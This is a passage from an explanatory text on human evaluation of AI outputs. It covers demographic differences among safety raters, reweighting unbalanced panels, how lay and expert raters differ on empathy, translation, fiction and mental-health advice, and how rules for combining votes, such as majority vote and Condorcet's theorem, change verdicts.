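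DIVE, the dataset described in *Whose View of Safety?*, applies a similar design to generated images. The researchers divided 637 raters into 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each of 1,000 images received about 32 ratings, from 20 to 30 of these groups. Raters said how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful others would find it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely). The average scores were:

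| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latino | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 or over | 0.96 | 1.27 |

The largest gap was 0.43 points, between Black and White raters on harm to self, but the groups' scores overlapped heavily. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 57%, where 50% would mean no difference. It was 55% for women compared with men and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

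The groups differed less when they judged harm to others, and the 57% fell to 53%. Someone who isn't bothered by an image may still know that other people would be. *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of image safety, also found that White raters' scores for themselves and for others differed more than non-White raters' scores did. A developer who wants to know how many people an image would upset should therefore ask raters about their own reactions, because their guesses about others hide some of the differences between groups.

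As in DICES, some patterns appeared only when the researchers combined traits. They divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The youngest raters as a whole scored 1.04 and Black raters aged 44 or over scored 1.06, neither statistically significant. But the youngest Black raters scored 1.39, and Black raters aged 28 to 43 scored 1.30. Comparing raters by age alone would have missed this higher agreement, and comparing them by ethnicity alone would have attributed it to Black raters of every age.

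The researchers also simulated how often a panel's makeup would change the verdict. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each panel's scores, and checked which images only one of the two panels would flag. Of 450 images in the bias category, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters were each likely to flag 24 to 28 that the other raters would pass. That is about 6%, so the choice of panel usually didn't reverse the verdict. The share would probably be lower for ordinary outputs, because the researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters disagreed.

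### When groups use the same scale differently

Groups of raters can give different average scores even when they hold the same opinion. Suppose two people find a picture equally harmful, but one gives it a 2 because she saves the top of the scale for the worst thing imaginable, while the other gives it a 3. A developer who blocks anything that averages above 2.5 would block the picture if the panel were made up of people like the second rater, but not if they were like the first.

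Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, looked for such differences in the DIVE ratings. Five experts trained in safety rules had already marked each image as safe or unsafe. For each group of lay raters, the researchers sorted the images by the score the group gave them, from 0 to 4, and calculated the share of expert votes at each score that were "unsafe". If a group's scores track severity as the experts see it, that share should rise with each step up in score.

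The experts' "unsafe" votes rose least consistently with the scores of Latino and East Asian raters. Among East Asian raters, the votes didn't increase steadily between scores of 1 and 3. But both groups were about as good as the others at separating images of clearly different severity. Latino raters' scores tracked the experts' judgments least closely for sexual images, and East Asian raters' scores tracked them least closely for violent images.

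These results could reflect different uses of the scale or real disagreement with the experts about what is severe. The researchers didn't know the experts' backgrounds, which makes it harder to tell. The distinction matters because Mishra and colleagues suggest giving priority to images that the most responsive groups call highly unsafe. If the standard is how the public reacts, that would give more influence to the groups that happen to agree with the experts. A safer check would be to show every rater a few reference images with agreed descriptions, such as a mild insult and a graphic injury, and compare how each group scores them.

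### How little a person's group predicts

Several studies have found that knowing a rater's demographic group barely helps to predict that person's answers, though it should help if groups really judge differently.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people in Kumar's data. They trained a model to predict each person's ratings, then added information about the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random. The real groups did not improve predictions significantly more than the random ones. Among women, for example, the accuracy score was 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones.

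*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) revisited the question with a larger language model and five datasets, including DICES. This time, giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions if it had already seen other ratings by that person, but added almost nothing for new raters. Giving it an identification number for the rater helped much more, and adding demographics to the number brought no substantial further gain. The gain from demographics alone came mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, which allowed the model to identify them individually.

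Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in PluriHarms, the dataset of potentially harmful requests. Ten of the 13 demographic and psychological traits they tested had a statistically significant effect, but together the traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to combine. Most of the variation came from differences between the requests, which ranged from innocent to appalling.

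Homan and colleagues emphasise group differences, but their results also suggest that demographics add little once the individual rater is known. Their model explained 58.8% of the variation when it included only the identities of the rater and the conversation. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The comparison is rough because 44 raters hadn't given their race.

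Specific attitudes may predict ratings better. In *Who and What?* (2026), the only rater characteristics that consistently mattered for toxicity ratings were whether raters were fine with seeing the post and whether they thought it should be removed. This finding isn't very useful for recruiting a panel, though, because those answers are close to being toxicity judgments themselves.

### Why both findings can be true

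Suppose 48% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group would flag a certain reply. With thousands of raters, a researcher would easily detect the difference. But knowing which group a person belongs to wouldn't make a guess about their vote more accurate. Most people in both groups wouldn't flag the reply, so the best guess is always "no", which is right 56% of the time.

Group membership also explains very little of the variation in votes. Each group's rate is 4 percentage points from the overall rate of 44%, so the variance between groups is 0.04², or 0.0016. The total variance of a yes-or-no vote is 0.44 × 0.56, or about 0.246, so group membership explains about 0.65% of it.

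Demographics can affect a panel's result even when they only weakly predict how each member will rate. Individual quirks tend to cancel out as a panel grows, but a difference between groups doesn't cancel out if one of them is under-represented. Assuming that a group's average holds for each of its members is called the *ecological fallacy*. For example, the average differences in DIVE don't show that a particular Black woman will find a picture more harmful than a particular White man does.

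The two kinds of study therefore support different decisions. A developer estimating how many people would object to an image should worry about who is on the panel, but there is much less evidence to guide a developer who wants a model to answer as a 50-year-old Latino man would.

### Reweighting a lopsided panel

Survey researchers correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the groups it lacks. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the method to AI ratings. Each rater in a group gets the weight

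*w* = *P*/*S*,

where *P* is the group's share of the target population and *S* is its share of the panel.

If a population has two equal groups, and 30% of group A and 60% of group B would flag an item as offensive, then 45% of the population would flag it. Now suppose a company recruits 80 raters from A and 20 from B. At the same rates, 24 raters from A and 12 from B would flag the item, which is 36% of the panel.

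After weighting, each rater from A counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 of a person, and each rater from B counts as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 people. The flags from A then count for 15 and those from B for 30, which gives the correct 45%. If the company blocks anything that at least 40% of people find offensive, it would block the item based on the weighted result but not the unweighted one.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Half of the result now depends on only 20 people, so the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, and the company can't be confident that the true figure is above 40%. With 1,000 raters in the same proportions, the margin would be less than 4 points, and the company could be much more confident in its verdict.

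Eckman and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 3,000 tweets and a population split equally between stricter and more lenient people. When stricter people supplied only a third or a quarter of the ratings, models trained on those ratings gave poor estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive. The estimates worsened as the gap between the two types grew. Duplicating the stricter people's ratings until both types were equally represented largely corrected the estimates. But the models' yes-or-no decisions were about as accurate with every panel, so a developer who checked only those decisions would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which raters reported less often, duplication helped only on the tweets that divided people most.

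### What reweighting can't fix

The simulation favoured the method because, by design, rater type was the only source of systematic skew in the ratings. On a real platform, the people who volunteer may also differ from others in their demographic group. Suppose 60% of group B raters on the platform flag the item, but 80% of group B as a whole would. Reweighting would still give 45%, but the true figure would be 55%. DIVE's requirement that raters opt in to harmful content could cause this kind of error.

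Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the panel entirely. DIVE required its raters to have some college education, so its data can't show how people without any would have reacted. Reweighting also can't correct for misleading questions or for answers written by AI instead of by the raters.

Eckman and colleagues point out that reweighting a panel reduces bias only if the traits used for weighting are related to the ratings, and that it requires reliable figures on those traits for the whole population. If demographics explain little of why people disagree, weighting by demographics may correct little. Weighting by attitudes might work better, but a census doesn't record attitudes such as whether people think online abuse is a serious problem.

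The relevant traits also change with the task. Age hardly affected the average harm ratings in DIVE, but it was the most important trait when Petrova and colleagues asked people which of two chatbots they preferred. Out of 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of these differences are noise, since models of similar quality can swap places in a smaller sample. Still, a panel balanced by ethnicity but made up mostly of young people could produce a misleading ranking.

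### Whose judgment should count

Reweighting requires choosing which population the ratings should represent, and statistics can't settle that choice. DICES and DIVE recruited groups of roughly similar size so that researchers could compare them, so an average over all their raters doesn't describe the American public. Weighting the ratings to match the census would describe it better, but would also reduce the influence of the smaller groups. In the conversation about the lynching tree, the verdict would move toward the White raters' more lenient view. That is appropriate if the company wants to know what Americans in general think, but much less so if it wants to avoid hurting the people whom lynching was meant to terrorise.

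The choice becomes harder when a product is used in several countries. Suppose a chatbot has 90 million users in one country, where 20% find a reply offensive, and 10 million in another, where 70% do. If every user counts equally, 25% find the reply offensive. If both countries count equally, the figure is 45%. A company that blocks replies above a 40% threshold would allow this one under the first method and block it under the second. The company could also set a separate rule for each country.

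Ethnic categories are also hard to apply across different populations. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in several countries, but its ethnicity table for France counts people by whether they are immigrants. A French sample can match those figures while including very few Black citizens born in France. DIVE placed Middle Eastern raters in its East Asian group, so the group's average may not describe either set of raters well.

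Sometimes the law determines which population the panel should represent. For example, under the EU's guidelines on deep fakes, companies should consider children and elderly people in the likely audience. Otherwise, the developer should name the target population and explain why those people's reactions count before collecting any ratings, because a developer who waits for the results can choose whichever population approves of its product.

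## Where lay and expert raters disagree

A panel can match the public in age, gender and ethnicity and still contain no psychiatrists, translators or novelists. Whether it needs such experts depends on what it is judging. In comparisons of lay and expert ratings of the same texts, lay raters have often been more generous and agreed less with one another. Although these results seem to favor the experts, lay raters in at least one study came closer to the answer that mattered.

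### Empathy in text conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) uses 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, all co-authors, rated the conversations on 21 questions, such as how far the supporter had validated the other person's emotions. The paper compares their answers with those of crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks.

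They measured agreement with *weighted kappa*. Ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. The weighted version uses the square of the gap, so a one-point difference counts as 1 and a four-point difference as 16. The formula is

*κ*ᵥ = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average squared gap between two sets of ratings of the same conversations, and *D*ₑ is the average squared gap expected by chance. Identical ratings give 1, and chance agreement again gives 0.

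Median agreement between pairs of experts was 0.58. Kumar and colleagues report agreement between the crowd and the experts ranging from 0.10 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. Their discussion also gives a median of 0.20, but their table of results supports 0.33. The crowd's average rating was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions.

When one group rates more generously than the other, weighted kappa falls even if both rank the conversations identically. If experts give four conversations 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the crowd gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, kappa is only about 0.71, so some of the gap could come from how the two groups use the scale. But they also read the same words differently. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowd worker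 agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers judged the supporter's intentions rather than the message. The crowd workers may also have made less effort, and people who rarely write very empathic messages may not recognise them. In one of the four datasets, crowd workers had up to an hour of training but still didn't reach the experts' level of agreement. Averaging several crowd workers' ratings didn't close the gap either.

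However, for six of the questions the researchers also had ratings from the people who had described their problems. These questions asked whether the response would make that person feel understood, accepted or cared for. The crowd's answers matched the person's own better than the experts' did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that both the crowd and the people seeking support may have given high ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings agree even if the crowd had no insight. Even so, the result doesn't support using experts for these questions. Since 0.33 is still weak agreement, researchers who want to know whether someone felt understood would do better to ask that person.

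Other questions on the same forms don't depend on anyone's feelings. One was about how much the supporter had used paraphrasing to show understanding. Someone who knows what paraphrasing is can check this in the text, whether or not the other person was grateful.

### Claims of human parity in machine translation

Translation accuracy is close to an independent standard, because a fluent English sentence can still misstate the Chinese original. In 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They based this on ratings from bilingual crowd workers, who scored the machine's sentences about as highly as the human ones.

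Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, re-examined the same translations. They had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank a human translation and two machine translations of 299 sentences. Both groups ranked the human translation first, but the margin was statistically significant only for the professionals. The professionals also agreed more with one another (a kappa of 0.25 versus 0.13). The study had only five raters, and the three researchers were not typical lay people, since they were native Chinese speakers who worked on language professionally. But if even they noticed less than the professional translators, ordinary crowd workers probably would too.

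Expertise didn't help much when raters saw too little of the text. Professional translators comparing single sentences for accuracy preferred the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the machine translation 37.0% of the time and the human one 52.0%. In one article about a festival in Hong Kong, the machine translated its name as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. An English reader who saw only the second sentence would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

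Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem with the original test. Half of its Chinese texts were translations from English, and translated texts tend to be simpler and so easier for a machine to translate. On texts originally written in Chinese, they found that the machine had not reached human parity.

The choice of raters also affected how systems ranked. In the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, crowd workers scored eight Chinese-to-English systems and one professional human translation, and the human translation came last. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in these texts. The scoring usually deducted 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. On this measure, the same human translation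 came second out of ten, behind another human translation.

The new method, rather than the new raters, could have caused that change. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals score the translations on the same simple scale from 0 to 6. On average, the professionals gave the two human translations 4.34 and 4.29 and the best machine translation 4.03. The crowd gave the human translations 5.09 and 5.03 and awarded its highest score, 5.11, to a machine translation. All ten of the crowd's averages fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so the crowd was more generous than the professionals and less able to distinguish good translations from better ones.

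Earlier research supported using crowd workers. Läubli and colleagues point out that those studies tested older systems and compared crowd workers with the systems' developers rather than with professional translators. Older systems also made cruder mistakes, which untrained raters could notice. So a panel that was once a good substitute for experts can stop being one as outputs improve, even if the raters and procedure stay the same.

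### Fiction before and after fine-tuning

An original story has no source text to check it against, so it's less clear whose judgment should prevail. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what the new passage should contain.

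The researchers gave the same material to three language models released in 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). They then *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further on chosen texts) to make a separate version for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete books except the passage to be imitated.

The 28 writers and 131 college-educated general readers from Prolific compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. Three writers and five general readers voted on each pair, and the majority within each group decided. The AI passage won the following share of pairs:

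| | Writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, before fine-tuning | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Writing quality, after fine-tuning | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closeness to the author's style, before | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closeness to the author's style, after | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the writers clearly preferred human prose and the general readers had no clear preference. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's prose, and the remaining difference between them was not statistically significant.

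*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) had used the same design with 516 general readers and counted every individual choice. This larger group did significantly favour the AI's writing quality before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they chose the AI passage for quality about 70% of the time, while the writers chose it 58% of the time. That gap was significant, so fine-tuning narrowed the disagreement but did not remove it. The two papers draw on the same kind of passages and the same pool of writers, so their results are not independent.

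The earlier paper reports its results as odds ratios, which can make preferences look larger than they are. General readers chose the fine-tuned AI's style 80% of the time. The odds ratio for this preference is 16.65, but that doesn't mean nearly 17 readers chose the AI for each one who chose the human. At 80%, the odds of choosing the AI are 4 to 1 and the odds of choosing the human are 1 to 4, and dividing the first by the second gives 16.

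Fine-tuning seems to have narrowed the gap by removing habits that the writers disliked and the general readers tolerated. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the AI passages before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. Before fine-tuning, writers were less likely to choose passages that the detector scored as more artificial, but general readers didn't penalise them. Chakrabarty and colleagues emphasise clichés, which accounted for 16% of the link between the detector's score and the writers' choices. Three measured features together accounted for about 25%, so most of the link remains unexplained.

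The two groups also gave different reasons for their choices. General readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. The writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images, and they quoted the text more often. One general reader complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. The complaint is valid as a statement of that reader's taste, but not as a judgment of the imitation, because long sentences make the passage more like Wallace's writing.

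Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for a similar pattern across five earlier sets of ratings from 101 readers. Business students preferred AI-written synopses in 57.6% of comparisons. In two datasets rated by critics and other literary professionals, the raters preferred the AI writing in 13.1% and 2.2% of comparisons. But the students compared a small model's writing with that of average writers, while the professionals compared AI writing with work by the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron or stories from *The New Yorker*. The gap may therefore reflect the quality of the human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by showing both groups the same pairs.

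Marco and colleagues also estimated which features of a text best predicted each reader's choices. The readers fell into two groups, one mostly lay and the other mostly expert. The mostly lay group gave more weight to readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, while the mostly expert group gave more weight to themes, rhythm and changes of feeling. Lay readers and experts had rated different stories, so the stories could account for some of this difference. But the difference does fit the reasons people gave in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study.

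### Experts in name and experts who disagree

Comparisons like these assume that the experts have the relevant skill. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a text referred to one person or to several. Crowd workers on Prolific who described themselves as experts in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with training in the language scored 80.8%, although English was the first language of the crowd workers but not of the students. The researchers suspect that the workers misunderstood what Prolific meant by expertise. A developer who relied on these self-descriptions to recruit experts would have got raters no more accurate than the other crowd workers.

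Experts also disagree on hard cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between subject experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that also divided language models. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored 21 AI-written research plans and differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point improvement the study was trying to detect.

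Experts may disagree because a case is unclear or because they are applying different standards, and numbers alone can't show which. A study of mental health advice interviewed the experts afterwards to find out.

### Three psychiatrists and three ideas of good care

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages that people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, and collected 360 responses from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three psychiatrists rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm. They first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and practising together.

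The psychiatrists still agreed very little. The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, rather than from differences between raters or random error. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor, and the psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed least about responses on attention deficit disorder, while responses to people with suicidal thoughts were among the most divisive.

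Much of the disagreement was systematic, most clearly for "boundaries", which covered how well a response explained the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Expert A mostly gave 3, 4 or 5. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2.

The interviews showed why. Expert C gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot can't know how isolated or vulnerable its user is. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their general priorities also differed. A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold response would make a person close the chat and not try again. C thought that advice suited to one cultural community might be completely wrong for another.

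Averaging such ratings can produce a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. Suppose one response sends the user to a doctor but never mentions that it comes from an AI, so A gives it 4 and C gives it 2. Another response says it comes from an AI but suggests no help, so A gives it 2 and C gives it 4. Both responses average 3, so a model trained on the averages would learn to treat them as equally good, even though each psychiatrist sees a clear difference between them.

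The study has only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of a school of thought from one person's habits. The experts were also interviewed after rating the responses, so they may have given neater reasons for their scores than they had at the time. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm, so it's unclear whether C found the responses more dangerous than the others did. But the pattern for boundaries is too regular to be due to chance.

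Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice together would help, even if it made the scores converge, because one expert would have to give up a defensible view of good care. That seems right for empathy or cultural fit. The dispute about boundaries looks easier to settle, since it concerns what the chatbot's rule should be. If a developer decides that every response must state that it comes from an AI, raters A and C can both check whether it does. Psychiatrists can advise on that decision, but patients should be heard too.

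Many of these ratings also involve a factual question, whether the person gets help and recovers, which nobody rating a single response can observe. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The psychiatrists could only predict the outcome, and training doesn't guarantee good predictions. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of many studies in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

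### When training helps and when it disqualifies

For an independent standard, the best raters are those most likely to get the answer right. They are usually trained, like the professional translators who caught errors that the crowd missed. Lay people may also trust wrong advice when it is stated confidently. But the pronoun study and the record on suicide prediction show that professional credentials don't guarantee accuracy. A developer can test candidates on items with known answers and keep those who do well, whatever their qualifications.

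For an observer-defined standard, the best raters are members of the target population, and training can disqualify someone who would otherwise belong. Suppose a fake photograph fools 90% of the public but only 10% of forensic image analysts. A panel with equal numbers of each would put the figure at 50%. The analysts are right that the picture is fake, but including them understates how often it fools the public, which is what the panel was meant to measure. American courts bar experts from the intrinsic test in copyright for a similar reason. People who use chatbots heavily may also be poor stand-ins for the public when judging whether a text seems human, because some of them have learned to spot AI writing.

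Training doesn't disqualify anyone if the target population has it too, as the choir directors did in *Dawson v. Hinshaw Music*.

The idealised observer falls between these cases because the standard may require more knowledge than lay people have, without requiring an expert's values. If a rule refers to a reasonable colleague, an expert can explain to the panel that a certain word is a slur and then let the raters judge the message. The expert should explain only what the imagined colleague would know. If the expert also tells the panel how offensive the message is, the panel's verdict will partly be the expert's.

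Many rating tasks combine several standards, so it makes sense to divide them among different raters. On the empathy forms, trained raters could check whether the supporter gave unwanted advice, and the recipient could report whether the response helped them feel understood. For a translated novel, a bilingual professional can check the meaning against the original, while readers judge whether the book is enjoyable.

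For *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues recruited 15 avid readers who reported reading 12 to 120 books a year. The readers received the openings of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels in two English versions, the published human translation and one from a system built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. After reading about 30 pages of each version, they preferred to continue with the human one in 19 of 30 cases, which could be chance. When they compared short passages side by side, they chose the human version in 522 of 772 cases, a statistically significant preference.

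These readers are a better match for the novels' audience than a general crowd, and professional translators might notice things that the audience never would. But the study can't establish that either version was faithful, because someone who had never seen the Polish original might not notice that an AI translation had left out a joke. The method of comparison also matters, because people who buy a novel rarely read two translations side by side and mark the weak phrases in each.

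### Literary quality as a contested standard

The rule is harder to apply to literary quality, because people disagree about which kind of standard it is. If good writing is whatever readers enjoy, the standard is observer-defined, and the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study were entitled to prefer the AI's writing. But if good writing has merits that untrained readers tend to miss, the writers' judgment should count for more.

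David Hume defended a version of the second view in 1757. He held that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, who have practice, make comparisons and are free from prejudice. The writers come closer to that description than the general readers. They gave more detailed reasons, and their kappa for writing quality before fine-tuning was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers.

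But agreement among people from a few American writing programmes may reflect what those programmes teach. The writers also didn't always apply the standards they professed. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after revealing which passages came from an AI. One admitted that he or she had looked mainly for readability and had perhaps chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique". By that account, this trained reader judged partly as the general readers did. Several others lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. The results alone don't justify that loss of confidence, since a passage can be good whoever or whatever wrote it.

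More ratings won't settle whether trained taste is knowledge or just another taste, but a particular decision may not require an answer. A publisher who wants to know what will sell should ask likely buyers, and a prize committee meant to reward originality can reasonably rely on critics.

In American copyright law, one factor in fair use is whether copying harms the market for the original work. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon argue that their results bear on this factor because general readers resemble the book-buying public more than trained writers do. If general readers accept AI imitations of an author, that author could lose sales even if critics object. The evidence for lost sales is indirect, because the general readers were paid to compare short excerpts without prices or author names, and they may not buy literary fiction at all.

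A company that has tested its model only on general readers can truthfully advertise that they preferred the model's stories to those of trained writers. To claim that the stories are better literature, it would also need to explain why those readers' preferences should be the standard for literary quality.

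## Turning many ratings into one verdict

Even a well-chosen panel gives separate answers that someone has to combine into one decision. Developers often take a majority vote without considering other rules, but the choice of rule can determine whether a chatbot's reply passes.

### Four rules applied to the same ratings

Suppose 20 raters score two replies for offensiveness from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and a score of 2 or more counts as an objection. For reply A, 12 raters give a 1 and 8 give a 4. For reply B, 9 raters give a 0 and 11 give a 2. Reply A badly offends a minority, while reply B mildly offends just over half the panel.

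| Rule | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote: block if more than half object | Allow (40% object) | Block (55% object) |
| Mean score: block if the average is 2 or more | Block (2.2) | Allow (1.1) |
| Minority threshold: block if at least a quarter object | Block (40% object) | Block (55% object) |
| Whole distribution: publish every score | No verdict | No verdict |

The majority vote and the mean give opposite verdicts on both replies. A majority vote ignores how strongly people object. The mean accounts for strength, but it treats one rater's 4 as equal to four raters' 1s, and people may not use the scale that way. Publishing the whole distribution lets others apply their own rule later, but the chatbot still has to send the reply or withhold it.

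When a standard is defined by how observers react, a developer should report the share of people who react that way, and use a majority vote only if the standard means "more than half". In British trade mark law, for example, a minority can be enough, because the test is whether a significant proportion of the public would be confused. The mean suits questions about an amount, such as how much viewers enjoy a film on average.

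When the correct answer doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, a majority vote can work well if the raters are usually right, though it makes sense to give more weight to raters who have done better on items with known answers. No rule for combining votes can produce the view of an idealised observer.

Minority thresholds also need large panels, because a few careless answers can trigger them in a small one. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless reply by mistake, and a company blocks any reply to which at least 10% of the panel objects. With 20 raters, two mistakes are enough to block a reply, and the company would block about 26% of harmless replies. With 100 raters, it would take ten mistakes, and the company would block about 3%.

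### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a strong mathematical argument for majority voting on questions that have a correct answer. Suppose an odd number of raters choose between two answers, and each rater has the same probability *p* of being right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If *p* is above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than a single rater, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If *p* is below 50%, adding raters makes the majority less accurate, and its accuracy approaches zero.

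Three raters who are each right 60% of the time show how this works. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For *n* raters, the probability is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs over every *i* greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* raters from *n*.

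With 11 raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time. But if each rater is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 37% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 16%. A developer who hires more people to check claims that most people get wrong will get worse labels.

A majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater even when raters are right more than half the time on average, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on easy items and 30% of the time on hard ones, and half the items are of each kind. Their average accuracy is 60%. A majority of 11 gets almost every easy item right but only about 8% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is about 54%. Adding more raters would bring its accuracy closer to 50%, because the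 majority would get nearly every easy item right and nearly every hard one wrong.

### What shared errors cost

The raters in that example may never have spoken to one another, but their errors are still correlated because the same items mislead all of them. Raters can also make the same errors because they read the same badly written instructions or believe the same myth.

A standard formula shows how much this reduces the value of a panel. If *k* raters' errors each have variance *σ*², and any two raters' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error is

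(*σ*²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

If the errors were independent, the variance would be just *σ*²/*k*. The panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller panel of independent raters, whose size is

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

With 100 raters and a correlation of 0.1, this effective number is about 9. Adding 900 more raters raises it only to 9.9, and it can never exceed 10. Ten raters whose errors correlate at 0.01 give the same effective number as the original 100.

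Reducing the correlation between raters' errors may therefore be cheaper than enlarging the panel. A developer can recruit from several places, fix confusing instructions and stop raters from seeing one another's answers. To estimate the correlation, the developer needs items with known answers, since raters may agree simply because they are right.

### When there is no right answer to find

Condorcet's theorem assumes that each rater has some probability of being right. If the question is whether a joke is in good taste, and only people's reactions determine the answer, there is no such probability, so the theorem can't show that the majority is likely to be correct.

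The arithmetic still works if "right" means "agrees with most of the public", but then it only shows how well the panel predicts a vote of the whole public. Suppose 60% of the public thinks a generated picture looks real. A randomly chosen rater has a 60% chance of sharing that view, so the majority of a panel of 11 will share it about 75% of the time. This gives no reason to think the majority of the public should prevail over the other 40%.

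Someone who believes moral questions have correct answers can apply the theorem to them, but only after showing that raters answer correctly more than half the time. Agreement among the raters can't show this.

### More items or more raters

Developers with a fixed budget have to choose between having a few people rate many items and having many people rate a few items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to study this choice in *Forest vs Tree*.

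The researchers started with five datasets of real ratings. These covered toxic comments, chatbot safety (DICES), offensive language across 21 countries (D3code) and tweets about jobs, which supplied two datasets because raters had answered two questions about them. From each dataset, they estimated how opinion varied from item to item, then generated as many artificial items and ratings as they needed.

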